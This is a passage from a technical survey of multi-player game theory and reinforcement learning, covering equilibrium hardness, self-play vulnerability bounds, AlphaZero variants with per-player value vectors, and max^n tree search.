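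Other results strengthen the case that equilibria are hard to find. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) proved that the 2003 algorithm is close to the best possible even as the permitted error shrinks, assuming PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has since reported a proof of the conjecture, which, if correct, leaves PPAD-ETH as the only assumption.

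More players make the problem worse. The best error that known polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee is about ½ for three players and approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Any strategies satisfy an error of 1. Deng and colleagues proved that, if PPAD-ETH holds, then for every fixed error below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error.

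A fast algorithm would not save the two agents in the coordination game, though. Both of them had already found an equilibrium.

### What low regret leads to

Self-play with low regret avoids the cost of computing a Nash equilibrium by reaching something weaker. Suppose each player's regret over T rounds of self-play is at most ε per round. Pick one of the T rounds at random and call the resulting distribution over joint play μ. The condition on regret then says that for every player i and every fixed strategy x,

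average of uᵢ(x, others' play) ≤ average of uᵢ(actual play) + ε,

where both averages are over μ. When ε is zero, this is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium: no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others keep playing as they did. Low regret therefore leads to such an equilibrium in any game, whatever the number of players and whatever the payoffs add up to.

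In general, having no regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, because μ describes the players' joint choices. Suppose that in the coordination game both players choose a in half of the rounds and both choose b in the rest, for example by switching after every round. Each earns 1 per round. Always playing a would have earned ½, so neither has any regret, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

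After training, a program keeps only its own side of this arrangement, an average strategy of playing a or b with probability ½ each. Two agents that play this strategy independently match only half the time, so each earns ½ on average instead of 1.

MacQueen and Wright compare the missing ingredient to a traffic light, which coordinates drivers by showing each of them a signal. In self-play, the shared history of the training run can coordinate the players instead. A new partner has no access to that history. In practice, many learning algorithms would settle on a or b in this game instead of alternating, but low regret alone does not require them to.

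In the coordination game, the separated strategies are at least a Nash equilibrium, if a poor one. They need not be. MacQueen and Wright give this example:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Row plays b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose both players always choose the same action, a half the time and b the other half. Each averages ½. Row would average 0 by always playing a and −½ by always playing b, so Row has no reason to commit to either. The same holds for Column with a and b swapped. If the players instead choose independently with the same frequencies, each averages −¼, and Row could do better by always playing a, which earns 0. The independent strategies are therefore neither a Nash equilibrium nor a coarse correlated equilibrium.

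Losing correlation does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game. One player's gain from correlation is the other's loss, so they cannot both be worse off without it. When the passive third player from earlier is added, the first two can both gain from coordinating because the third player bears the loss.

A designer could aim for a stronger goal, a correlated equilibrium, which works like a coarse one except that each player sees its own signal before deciding whether to ignore it. Researchers have long regarded correlated equilibria as much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, since linear programming finds them from an explicit payoff table. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, proved that this advantage disappears in polytope games, a broad class in which players have too many strategies to list. In these games,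 finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Even if one were found, it would not solve the problem of strangers, because, like a coarse equilibrium, it depends on signals that a new partner does not receive.

### Measuring the loss against new opponents

MacQueen and Wright set out to find which games let self-play keep its guarantees. They measure the danger by a strategy's vulnerability, the difference between its payoff with its training partners and its payoff with the worst new ones. If s is the set of strategies that self-play produced, with each player now acting independently, then

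Vulᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − min over t of uᵢ(sᵢ, t).

Here sᵢ is player i's own strategy, and t ranges over the strategies that the new opponents might use. In the coordination game, an agent that always plays a has a vulnerability of 1, since its payoff can fall from 1 to 0, while an agent that tosses a coin has a vulnerability of 0. Vulnerability therefore measures only how far the payoff can fall, not whether it was good to begin with.

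Opponents may be allowed to play any strategy, or only strategies that other self-play runs could produce. The choice matters because a player with its own interests rarely tries to do as much damage as possible.

### Games that split into pairs

The theory begins with polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others, using the same strategy in all of them. A player's payoff is the sum of the results:

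uᵢ = sum over opponents j of uᵢⱼ(i's strategy, j's strategy).

In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the players' payoffs add up to the same number whatever happens. These games keep some of the guarantees that are otherwise lost with more than two players. For example, if each player independently uses their own marginal strategy from a coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

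To see why, suppose player i commits to a fixed strategy x. Player i's payoff against each opponent j depends only on x and how often j plays each strategy, so i's total payoff is the same whether the opponents' choices are correlated or independent. If μ is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, player i can therefore earn at most its average payoff under μ, plus ε, against the independent strategies. The average payoffs under μ total c across all n players, so the best responses together earn at most c + nε. The payoffs under the independent strategies also total c, so the players' possible gains from switching total at most nε. Since none of these gains is negative, no player can gain more than nε.

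Low-regret self-play thus finds a Nash equilibrium in these games, as it does in two-player zero-sum games. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves a similar result for some games with many states. Linear programming can also find an equilibrium in constant-sum polymatrix games, according to *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025). However, *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) explains that in polymatrix games without the constant sum, even an approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-hard to find when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

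### An equilibrium that leaves a player exposed

The other half of the two-player guarantee, safety against unfamiliar opponents, is harder to recover. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other. Attacking player 0 earns β if player 0 relaxes and nothing if player 0 defends. An attack between players 1 and 2 takes β from the victim only if the victim was attacking player 0.

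The payoffs when player 0 relaxes are:

| Player 1 attacks | Player 2 attacks | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player 2 | player 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| player 0 | player 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| player 2 | player 0 | −β | β | 0 |
| player 0 | player 0 | −2β | β | β |

Suppose player 0 relaxes while the others attack each other. Everyone gets 0. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, it wins β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, so it gains nothing. The same is true of player 2 with the roles swapped. Player 0 would gain nothing by defending, because no one is attacking it. The three strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

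If players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, however, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. Player 0's vulnerability is therefore 2β, even though the game is constant-sum polymatrix and self-play reached an exact equilibrium. Defending would have guaranteed player 0 a payoff of 0, but relaxing and defending earned the same payoff during training, so training did not favour the safer choice.

### When pairwise play is stable

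In Offense-Defense, relaxing is safe only because the attackers are occupied with each other. The two-player game between players 0 and 1 is not in equilibrium on its own, since player 1 could gain β in it by attacking. MacQueen and Wright call a set of strategies γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ in any one of the two-player games by changing strategy, ignoring the other games. The Offense-Defense equilibrium is only β-subgame stable.

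If every equilibrium of a constant-sum polymatrix game is γ-subgame stable, then a player with n − 1 opponents has a vulnerability of at most (n − 1)γ. The proof considers each pair separately. A pair's payoffs add up to a constant, so the player loses exactly what the opponent gains in that pair, which is at most γ. The opponents cannot do more damage by working together, because each affects only its own pair with the player. For Offense-Defense, the bound is 2β, which is exactly the most player 0 can lose.

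Few real games split neatly into pairs. MacQueen and Wright therefore allow a game to differ from a constant-sum polymatrix game by up to δ in every payoff. Their main bound is

Vulᵢ(s) ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

The bound includes 2δ because the approximation can overstate the payoff with new opponents by δ and understate the payoff from training by δ. The bound also requires approximate equilibria of the simpler game to be stable, because a coarse correlated equilibrium of the real game may correspond to one of them.

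In a two-player constant-sum game, γ = δ = 0, so the bound is 0 and equilibrium strategies have no vulnerability. For the coordination game, the nearest constant-sum game gives both players ½ in every cell, so δ is ½. Nobody can gain anything in that constant-sum game, so γ is 0. The bound is then 1, the full amount that an agent playing *a* can lose.

A game can also be far from a constant-sum polymatrix game overall but close to one when people play sensibly. In Bad Card, a small card game named by MacQueen and Wright, a dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good cards. A player who calls with the bad card gets β if both opponents fold and −β if at least one of them calls. These payoffs can't be written as a sum of pairwise payoffs, because then the payoffs for "both call" and "both fold" would have the same total as the payoffs for the two cases in which only one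 opponent calls, but the totals are 0 and −2β. Folding a good card is always a mistake in this game, and if players never do it, the game is exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game.

A second version of the bound requires the game to be close to a stable constant-sum polymatrix game only for the strategies that self-play can produce, but it covers only opponents who use those strategies.

### Leduc poker and Tiny Hanabi

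MacQueen and Wright tested this version on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card for each player and one shared card. They trained strategies by running CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, 900 times from different random starting points, and divided the results into 30 groups of 30. For each group, a second program adjusted the payoffs of a constant-sum polymatrix game until it was as close as possible to Leduc poker and as stable as possible for those strategies.

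On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004. With three players the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026. The researchers also matched the strategies within each group against one another and recorded the largest loss. The bound was 1.89 to 3.05 times this loss, and 2.51 times on average, so the largest loss was typically about 0.01. Strategies from separate self-play runs thus worked almost as well against one another as against their own training partners.

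The strategies were also close to a Nash equilibrium, although no theorem guarantees this for three players. No player could gain more than 0.013 by switching strategies. Ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation came within 0.017 of an equilibrium after 10,000 iterations, whereas an earlier study had reported 0.130 after 100 million.

For comparison, MacQueen and Wright used a toy version of Hanabi, the cooperative card game. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals. The other two players must both name the hand, and everyone earns 1 if they succeed and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, so different training runs learned opposite codes. When players with opposite codes played together, their payoff could fall from 1 to about 0. The closest constant-sum polymatrix game paid everyone ½ whatever happened, which gave δ = ½, γ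 close to 0 and a bound of about 1.

The contrast fits the theory, but the Leduc result is not a guarantee against every opponent. All the strategies came from the same algorithm and were fairly similar. On a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (no overlap), the most different pair in a group typically differed by 0.22. The group with the most varied strategies also had the largest losses. The second program used the same match-ups that the researchers used to test the bound, so the analysis explains why those strategies did well together but doesn't predict how they would do against a different kind of player.

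MacQueen and Wright conjecture that something similar explains why programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. Strong players, human or machine, may stay in a part of the game that behaves almost like a collection of stable two-player contests. Hold'em is too large for them to check this directly. If they are right, the program's safety depends on its opponents playing well, and might not hold at a table with a reckless player or two colluding ones. In Diplomacy, where alliances matter, an agent trained by self-play did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like humans.

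## Replacing the win/loss result with a score vector in AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero uses a single result per game to record the outcome for both players. Petosa and Balch replaced this result with a score vector and adapted the search, network and training to it. Because DeepMind had not released AlphaZero's code, they first wrote their own version from its papers.

### What changes in the program

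The search has to cycle through all the players instead of alternating between two. With three players, player 1 makes the first, fourth and seventh moves. The network's input also has to show whose turn it is and which pieces belong to whom. For three-player tic-tac-toe on a 3×5 board, the input consists of six 3×5 grids, three showing the players' pieces and three marking whose turn it is.

When the game ends, the rules return a score vector z, which is (1, −1, −1) if player 1 wins and (0, 0, 0) for a tie. Every position in that game gets the same z as its training target, whereas AlphaZero's target changes sign with the player to move.

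The value head now predicts a vector v with one expected payoff per player. The policy head is unchanged because only one player moves at a time.

Each simulation in the search still ends at a new position, which the value head evaluates. The program then goes back up the path and updates the average result of each move, using the entry of v that belongs to the player who made the move. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each make one move on the way down, and the network's estimate for the new position is

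v = (0.3, −0.7, −0.5).

| Move by | Visits before | Average before | Entry added | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Player 2 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.7 | −0.50 |
| Player 3 | 0 | none | −0.5 | −0.50 |

Player 1's move had a total of 0.3 from three visits. It now has 0.6 from four, so its average rises to 0.15. The average for player 2's move falls. If player 2 has another move with an average of −0.40, that move now has the better average, and later simulations will tend to try it more.

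AlphaZero's sign flip would give wrong values here. Starting from player 1's value of 0.3, it would add 0.3 to player 1's move, −0.3 to player 2's and 0.3 to player 3's, as if player 3 were on player 1's side. On a longer path, player 1's next move would be the fourth and would receive −0.3, so the search would treat player 1 as its own opponent.

The last change is to the training loss. AlphaZero's squared error, (z − v)², becomes an average over the n players, while the term that pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards the search's distribution π stays the same. Leaving out the term that keeps the parameters small, the loss is

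L = (1/n) · [(z₁ − v₁)² + … + (zₙ − vₙ)²] − π · log p.

If player 1 goes on to win after the estimate above, the errors are 0.7, −0.3 and −0.5. Their squares sum to 0.83, so the value part of the loss is 0.83/3, or about 0.28. Dividing by n stops the value part from growing relative to the policy part just because the game has more players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the score vector is (z, −z). If the network's two outputs are also exact opposites, the n-player formula gives the same loss as AlphaZero's.

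However, the formula doesn't force the network's outputs to sum to the correct total. In a constant-sum game, the last player's payoff can be calculated from the others, but the network predicts all n payoffs separately and has to learn this relation from examples.

Petosa and Balch note that earlier literature had already described this kind of search, under the name MCTS-maxⁿ. It assumes that each player picks the move that looks best for itself, which is one of several possible assumptions about opponents. Petosa and Balch added the self-trained network.

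### Two small games and 48 games against people

They tested the program on two three-player games of their own, both won by getting three in a row. Tic-Tac-Mo is a version of tic-tac-toe on a 3×5 board and lasts at most 15 moves. Connect 3×3 is a version of Connect Four on the usual 6×7 board and can last up to 42.

Petosa and Balch trained on a much smaller scale than DeepMind, using one desktop computer for about 18 hours per game and 50 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. They used the same settings for both games.

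In the computer matches, one trained program faced two copies of plain MCTS, the older form that uses random play instead of a network. Each match had six games, one for every seating order. The trained program always used 50 simulations per move, while its opponents were given more and more. In Tic-Tac-Mo it never lost a match, and Petosa and Balch estimated that it was as strong as plain MCTS with at least 3,000 simulations. As a control, they ran plain MCTS with 50 simulations against the same opponents, and it always did worse than the trained program.

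The results for Connect 3×3 were weaker. The trained program tied or beat each opponent over six games, but its margin varied erratically as the opponents got stronger, and at one point the control did better. Some of this may be noise, since one different result can change the score of a six-game match considerably. The training loss also did not fall steadily.

Four graduate students then played six games of each kind against two copies of the program. For Tic-Tac-Mo, the copies ran 500 simulations per move.

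| Game | Student won | Tie | A copy of the program won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Mo | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Connect 3×3 | 5 | 0 | 19 |

Petosa and Balch report a 79 percent win rate for the program in Connect 3×3, which overstates its advantage because it held two of the three seats. If all three players were equally strong, the program's copies would win two thirds of the decisive games. The students would win 8 of 24 games on average, and 5 or fewer about 14 percent of the time. The Tic-Tac-Mo result is stronger evidence, because equally strong students would lose all 14 decisive games only about 0.3 percent of the time.

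Both calculations assume the games are independent, which is generous when four students played six games each. The students were also new to the games, and the two copies had trained against each other but not against the student.

The experiments show that the modified program can learn, and that the trained network improves on plain search in at least one small game. They don't show how much the score vector contributes, because Petosa and Balch didn't train a program with another kind of value output on the same games.

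### What a tie is worth

Petosa and Balch's scoring is not zero-sum, and this changes what the program tries to do.

Suppose a player will win with probability p and lose otherwise. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average payoff is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which equals the tie's payoff of 0 when p is ½. A tie is therefore worth as much as a 50 percent chance of winning. That is reasonable with two players, since 50 percent is an even share. With three players an even share is only a third.

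A small change removes the discrepancy. If a win pays (1, −½, −½), the average payoff is

p − ½(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5,

and this is 0 when p is ⅓. The payoffs now add up to zero after a tie and after a win.

The two codings can lead to different play in the same position. Suppose that if the players fight on, one of them is sure to win, with these chances:

| | Chance of winning | Average payoff if a win pays (1, −1, −1) | Average payoff if a win pays (1, −½, −½) |
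|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 45% | −0.10 | 0.175 |
| Player 2 | 30% | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Player 3 | 25% | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| Anyone, after a tie | | 0 | 0 |

Under Petosa and Balch's coding, all three players prefer a tie, even player 1, who is well ahead and would give up a 45 percent chance of winning to get it. Under the zero-sum coding, player 1 would rather play on, and only the other two prefer the tie. The three players can never all prefer a tie under this coding, because their average payoffs from playing on add up to zero and so can't all be negative.

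Multiplying all the payoffs in Petosa and Balch's coding by ¾ and adding ¼ leaves every player's preferences unchanged. The payoffs become (1, −½, −½) for a win and (¼, ¼, ¼) for a tie. Their program in effect played the zero-sum game with a quarter-point bonus for every player in a tie.

The choice of coding probably made little difference in Connect 3×3, because none of the students' 24 games ended in a tie, and the two codings are equivalent if ties never happen. In Tic-Tac-Mo, 10 of the 24 games were ties. Some of those ties may have happened only because three players fill a small board quickly, and a second training run under the other coding would be needed to tell. But Petosa and Balch highlight that the program "suffered no defeats" in Tic-Tac-Mo, and the coding they used encourages that kind of record. It rewards a player for avoiding defeat even when that means giving up good winning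 chances.

The problem grows with the number of players. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a tie is worth the same as a 50 percent chance of winning, even in a six-player game, where an even share is about 17 percent. Setting the loss to −1/(n − 1) makes a tie worth exactly a 1/n chance of winning for any number of players n.

One practical advantage of Petosa and Balch's coding is that the value vector shows how likely a tie is. The entries of (0.3, −0.7, −0.5) add up to −0.9, so the predicted chance of a winner is 90 percent. Adding 0.9 to each entry and halving the result gives the players' chances of winning, 60, 10 and 20 percent. With the zero-sum coding, the same forecast would be (0.45, −0.30, −0.15), but that vector also fits a game with no ties in which the players win about 63, 13 and 23 percent of the time. A network that predicted the chance of each result directly would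 avoid the trade-off, and the designer could attach the payoffs afterwards.

### A separate head for each player

Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, wanted a program that could learn any game from a formal description of its rules. They listed six assumptions built into AlphaZero: the game is zero-sum, it is symmetric between the players, it has two players, they alternate turns, it is played on a board with a network designed for it, and its rules are known. Their version, Generalised AlphaZero, keeps only the assumption that the rules are known.

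Goldwaser and Thielscher used a rule language that gives each player a reward between 0 and 100 at the end of the game. Their program divides this reward by 100, and each player tries to maximise its own result. Players can cooperate because each has its own reward and the rewards can rise together. Goldwaser and Thielscher present the change to a range of 0 to 1 as what makes cooperation possible, but the range has little to do with it, since chess scored 1 and 0 is as competitive as chess scored 1 and −1.

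The network starts with layers that all players share and then splits into one branch per player. Each branch has its own value head and policy head, whereas Petosa and Balch's network has a single policy head for the player to move. Separate policy heads matter in games with simultaneous moves, where the program needs a move from every player in the same position. The program picks all the moves at once and combines them to get the next position, so no player has to assume that the others already know its move, as it would if the program chose moves one player at a time. Separate branches also suit games in which the players have different roles and legal moves.

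Goldwaser and Thielscher changed the training target too. Instead of using the final result z alone, their program mixes it with q, the value that the search found for the position:

target = r · z + (1 − r) · q.

One reason to include q is that a single blunder late in a game can give a good position a bad final result. But q comes from the network's own estimates, so training on q alone can make those estimates drift away from actual results. In tests on Connect Four with r set to 0, ½ and 1, the even mixture (r = ½) did best and was used for the other games.

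They compared the trained program with plain MCTS, giving both two seconds per move and choosing the first two moves at random so that the games would differ. In Breakthrough, a two-player race game on a 6×6 board, the trained program won 49 or 50 games out of 50 after 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours. Part of its advantage might have been speed, since random play to the end of a Breakthrough game takes much longer than one network evaluation. So they also gave both programs 200 simulations per move, which left plain MCTS with three to eight times as much time, and the results barely changed. This supports the general-purpose network, but it isn't evidence about separate payoffs, because Breakthrough is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

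Their three-player Pacman is a better test. One player controls Pacman and the other two each control a ghost, so the ghosts are partners against Pacman. The ghosts caught Pacman in every run, and the researchers compared how many points Pacman collected before being caught. The trained program played the ghosts very well and Pacman less well, but overall it did better than plain MCTS. Goldwaser and Thielscher suggest that ghosts can do well just by heading towards Pacman, while Pacman needs a more complicated plan that their small network may not have been able to represent. Pacman also usually has only two or three moves to choose from, which reduces the advantage of AlphaZero's kind of search.

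### Why plain search won at Babel

In Babel, a fully cooperative game, three players move simultaneously to build a tower. Goldwaser and Thielscher compared a team of three trained programs with a team of three plain MCTS players. The trained team improved during 1,000 games of self-play but never outperformed the MCTS team.

They attribute this to consistency among the plain MCTS players. Three copies of the same search, given the same position, tended to choose compatible actions, which worked well in Babel. They also expected a more complex network and longer training to help.

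The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Mixed teams scored between the two pure teams. That could happen because a team with more plain MCTS players has more players acting in step, but it would also happen if each plain MCTS player were better at Babel.

If the explanation is right, the value head did not cause the trouble at Babel. A score vector lets the program represent a shared interest, but each player still chooses its own move, so the players can fail to coordinate even when the network predicts every player's reward correctly. In the coordination game, for example, the players do equally well by both choosing a or both choosing b.

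### Training value vectors without tree search

Some programs for these games don't predict every player's payoff. *SkyNet* (2026) describes a planner for games with hidden information that builds on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game works. The planner's value head predicts only the searching player's return, and the program never negates that value for the other players. This keeps the network small and works for any number of players. But the value head doesn't directly estimate the opponents' payoffs, which a max^n search needs at their turns.

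Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, went back to one value per player but trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy directly from the moves the program played. Unlike AlphaZero's training, PPO doesn't need a tree search to supply better moves to imitate.

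PPO depends on the advantage of a move, meaning how much better things turned out than the network had predicted. Researchers usually calculate it for one player. Li and colleagues calculate it for all players at once. After the move at step t, the prediction error is the vector

δₜ = rₜ + γ · v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ),

where rₜ holds the players' immediate rewards, v(s) is the value vector of position s, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. If the game has ended, the program leaves out the middle term. The advantage adds up these errors from the end of the game backwards:

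Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · Aₜ₊₁.

They set λ to 1, so the predictions for later positions cancel out. If the players receive rewards only at the end of the game, Aₜ is the discounted final score vector minus v(sₜ).

Suppose player 2 is to move, the network predicts (0.2, −0.3, −0.6), and player 3 eventually wins, for a score vector of (−1, −1, 1). Ignoring the discount, the advantage vector is

(−1.2, −0.7, 1.6).

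Player 2 made the move, so the program uses only −0.7 to update the policy, which makes that move less likely. Before the update, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch of moves. A clipping rule removes any gain in the training objective from changing a move's probability by more than about 30 percent of its old level in one round of updates. The value head learns from all three players' results, using squared error averaged over players, as Petosa and Balch did.

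Without a discount, adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which moves are best, but with γ below 1 it can. If a loss is scored as −1, a losing player gains by dragging the game out, because a loss 100 moves away counts for only about −0.37, whereas delay gains nothing if a loss is scored as 0. Discounting keeps a zero-sum score vector zero-sum, but it makes payoffs of 1 and 0 add up to less the longer the game lasts.

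| Program | Value output | Policy output |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | one number, for the player to move | one, for the player to move |
| Petosa and Balch | one number per player | one, for the player to move |
| Goldwaser and Thielscher | one number per player | one per player |
| *SkyNet* | one number, for the player who is searching | one |
| Li and colleagues | one number per player | one, for the player to move |

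Li and colleagues trained networks of this kind for 17 games, including hearts, contract bridge, a bargaining game and a cooperative box-pushing game. The same training method can therefore run on very different payoff structures, but most of the evidence still comes from two-player contests such as chess, Go and backgammon, which make up at least 12 of the 17 games.

The researchers mainly wanted language models to write new tree-search programs, and they used the trained networks to check whether those programs also worked with learned values. Averaged over five runs, the new programs ranked above AlphaZero's standard search rule in 52.9 percent of the 17 games, with a standard error of 8 points, so there was no clear difference. The experiment did not compare ways of representing value. The networks were fairly weak. In tests on ten board and card games, search with rules of thumb written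 by language models beat search with the PPO networks in nearly every head-to-head match.

### Where zero and scale still matter

AlphaZero's search adds an exploration bonus to each move's average result, so the scale of the payoffs affects how much it explores. Multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change the game, but if results run from −100 to 100 and the bonus stays the same size, the program will hardly explore. Goldwaser and Thielscher avoid this by dividing rewards by 100. Several of the search programs in Li and colleagues' experiments instead multiply the bonus by the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, so one program can handle games with different payoff scales.

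Hugging Face hosts an older copy of the tree-search code from OpenSpiel, the research library that Lanctot and colleagues introduced. The code supports any number of players and any payoffs, but only in games where players take turns and receive their payoffs at the end. At each move it adds up the acting player's own returns, as Petosa and Balch's program does. Comments in the code describe this as max^n with no "special handling for non-zero-sum games".

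After searching, this program ranks the moves by result and breaks ties by how often it visited each one. A move whose result the search has proved counts as that result, and any other move counts as 0. This is sensible when the possible results are 1, 0 and −1, because a proven win comes first, a proven loss comes last, and a proven draw competes with unproven moves on the number of visits.

If the same game is scored 1, ½ and 0 for a win, a draw and a loss, a proven draw counts as ½ and an unproven move still counts as 0. The program therefore takes the draw even if the unproven move has averaged 0.9 over thousands of visits. The players' preferences are the same under both scorings, but the program plays differently. In a game where all payoffs are positive, such as one that pays each player a number of points, it would choose any proven result over every unproven move.

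The same code gives an unvisited move an average of 0 when it uses AlphaZero's selection rule. Under Petosa and Balch's coding, where three equal players average −⅓ if there are no ties, untried moves would look better than usual and the search would spread out more. If all payoffs were positive, untried moves would look no better than the worst possible result. A designer who changes the score vector should therefore check the search for assumptions about zero, even if the value head can handle the new payoffs.

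### What game libraries check

Game libraries usually record what kind of payoffs a game has. OpenSpiel labels each game with its utility structure, such as ZERO_SUM for tic-tac-toe. A separate function, utility_sum, returns 0 for a zero-sum game, the fixed total for a constant-sum game and no value for a general-sum game. OpenSpiel's examples are 0 for tic-tac-toe and Leduc poker, and no value for the prisoner's dilemma, a standard general-sum game.

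Other libraries have similar features. Gambit's *API documentation* describes a property that shows whether a game is constant-sum; Gambit is a package for game-theory calculations. JuliaHub's *Multiplayer Interface* documents a toolkit for the Julia language in which each move should return rewards for all players. A game's developer can also declare that the game is zero-sum or that all players' rewards are identical.

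These labels don't mean that every algorithm in a library works for every kind of game. OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the documentation for the library's version of the program, states that its model "can play any 2-player game". But the network has only one value output, and one number can't describe both players' prospects in a two-player general-sum game, so the statement is only safe for zero-sum games. The page mostly covers an old TensorFlow version, along with a newer C++ one. It describes the code as illustrative and not designed to reach superhuman strength in Go or chess.

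The limit is in the network, since OpenSpiel's tree search already takes an evaluation for every player. To implement Petosa and Balch's version, a researcher could keep the search but would need to supply a network with one value per player and training code that stores the whole score vector.

A program should flip the sign of a player's value v to get the opponent's value only if the game has two players and their scores sum to zero. In a three-player zero-sum game, flipping the sign of one player's value doesn't give either of the others. If two players' scores sum to another constant k, the opponent's value is k − v, so a game scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss needs 1 − v.

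A check on the total can also be too strict. For example, a two-player game might pay (5, 0) when the first player wins and (0, 1) when the second player wins. The totals are 5 and 1, so utility_sum would return no value, as it does for the prisoner's dilemma. Dividing the first player's payoffs by 5 makes the total 1 in both cases without changing either player's preferences, so AlphaZero's single value would then be enough.

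## Tree search when each player has a separate score

A search program needs an assumption about what its opponents will do. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent wants whatever is worst for the program. When each player has a separate score, several assumptions are reasonable, and they can lead to different moves even if the program knows every payoff exactly.

### Max^n and the tie problem

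Luckhardt and Irani (1986), in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games*, extended minimax search to any number of players. Their method, max^n, gives a finished game its score vector as its value. At any earlier position s, the player to move, i, compares the positions s′ that it can reach:

V(s) = the vector V(s′) with the largest entry for player i.

The program passes the whole vector up the tree, although it uses only one entry to choose each move. If the game is too long to search to the end, the program stops at some depth and uses estimated vectors there.

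In a small three-player game, player 1 can stop at once or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses between A and B.

| Player 1's move | Player 2's reply | Score vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | none | (5, 4, 1) |
| Continue | A | (3, 5, 2) |
| Continue | B | (8, 5, 0) |

Player 2 gets 5 from either reply, so max^n has to break a tie. If it picks A, continuing is worth 3 to player 1, who should stop. If it picks B, continuing is worth 8, and player 1 should continue.

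Luckhardt and Irani proved that max^n finds a Nash equilibrium when it searches the whole tree. At every turn the player to move takes its best option, given what follows, so no player can gain by changing only its own plan. Every way of breaking a tie leads to an equilibrium, so they concluded that the choice between tied moves does not matter. In this game, though, one equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and the other gives 8. If player 1 continues, hoping player 2 will play B, but player 2 plays A, player 1 gets only 3.

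Suppose player 2 plays B with probability q. Continuing is then worth

3(1 − q) + 8q = 3 + 5q

to player 1, which is more than 5 if q is above 2/5. Player 2's payoffs contain no information about q.

This problem can't arise in a two-player zero-sum game. If two replies both give player 2 a score of y, they both give player 1 −y, so player 1 doesn't care which one player 2 picks. Dropping the zero-sum condition or adding a third player can cause it. Deleting player 3 from the table leaves a two-player general-sum game with the same tie. Changing the three score vectors to (4, 4, 2), (3, 5, 2) and (5, 5, 0) makes the scores always add up to 10, but player 1 still has to guess how player 2 will break the tie.

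Learned estimates rarely tie exactly, but near-ties cause the same problem. If a network values player 2's replies at 5.01 and 4.99, errors of 0.02 can switch the predicted reply and move player 1's value from 3 to 8. In a two-player zero-sum search, by contrast, changing every estimate by at most 0.02 changes the final value by at most 0.02.

### Guessing what opponents want

A program may also misjudge an opponent's aims. *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) measured how much this hurts a program's results in three-player Spades, a card game in which players bid how many tricks (rounds of play) they will win. Players lose points for missing a bid and, eventually, for winning too many extra tricks. Each player received seven cards, and the programs could see all the hands, so max^n could search every game tree to the end.

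One type of program tried to win as many tricks as possible, while the other tried to avoid extra tricks. When the two types played each other, the second won 59 percent of 600 games if it correctly assumed that its opponents were trying to win as many tricks as possible. It won 44 percent if it assumed that they were also avoiding extra tricks. Equally strong programs would each have won 50 percent, so the wrong assumption made the second type lose more often than it won.

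Sturtevant and Bowling proposed soft-max^n, which passes a set of vectors up the tree when an opponent's preference among them is unknown. In the small game, continuing would lead to the set {(3, 5, 2), (8, 5, 0)}. Player 1 still has to decide how to weigh the risk, and could compare either the worst case, 3, or the average, 5.5, with the certain 5. Sturtevant and Bowling used the average in their tests, but acknowledged that the vectors in a set needn't be equally likely.

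### Why most pruning fails

Alpha-beta pruning depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. With more players, a search can still prune some positions if no payoff is negative and the payoffs always add up to at most S. If player 2 can already get y at a position, player 1 can get at most S − y there. A program can stop searching that position if player 1 can get at least that much from another move. Korf (1991) calls this shallow pruning in *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning*.

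In the small game, S is 13. Examining A shows that player 2 can get 5, so player 1 can get at most 8 by continuing. That is more than the 5 from stopping, so the program must also examine B, which gives player 1 exactly 8. If S were 10, player 1 could get at most 5 by continuing, and the program could skip B.

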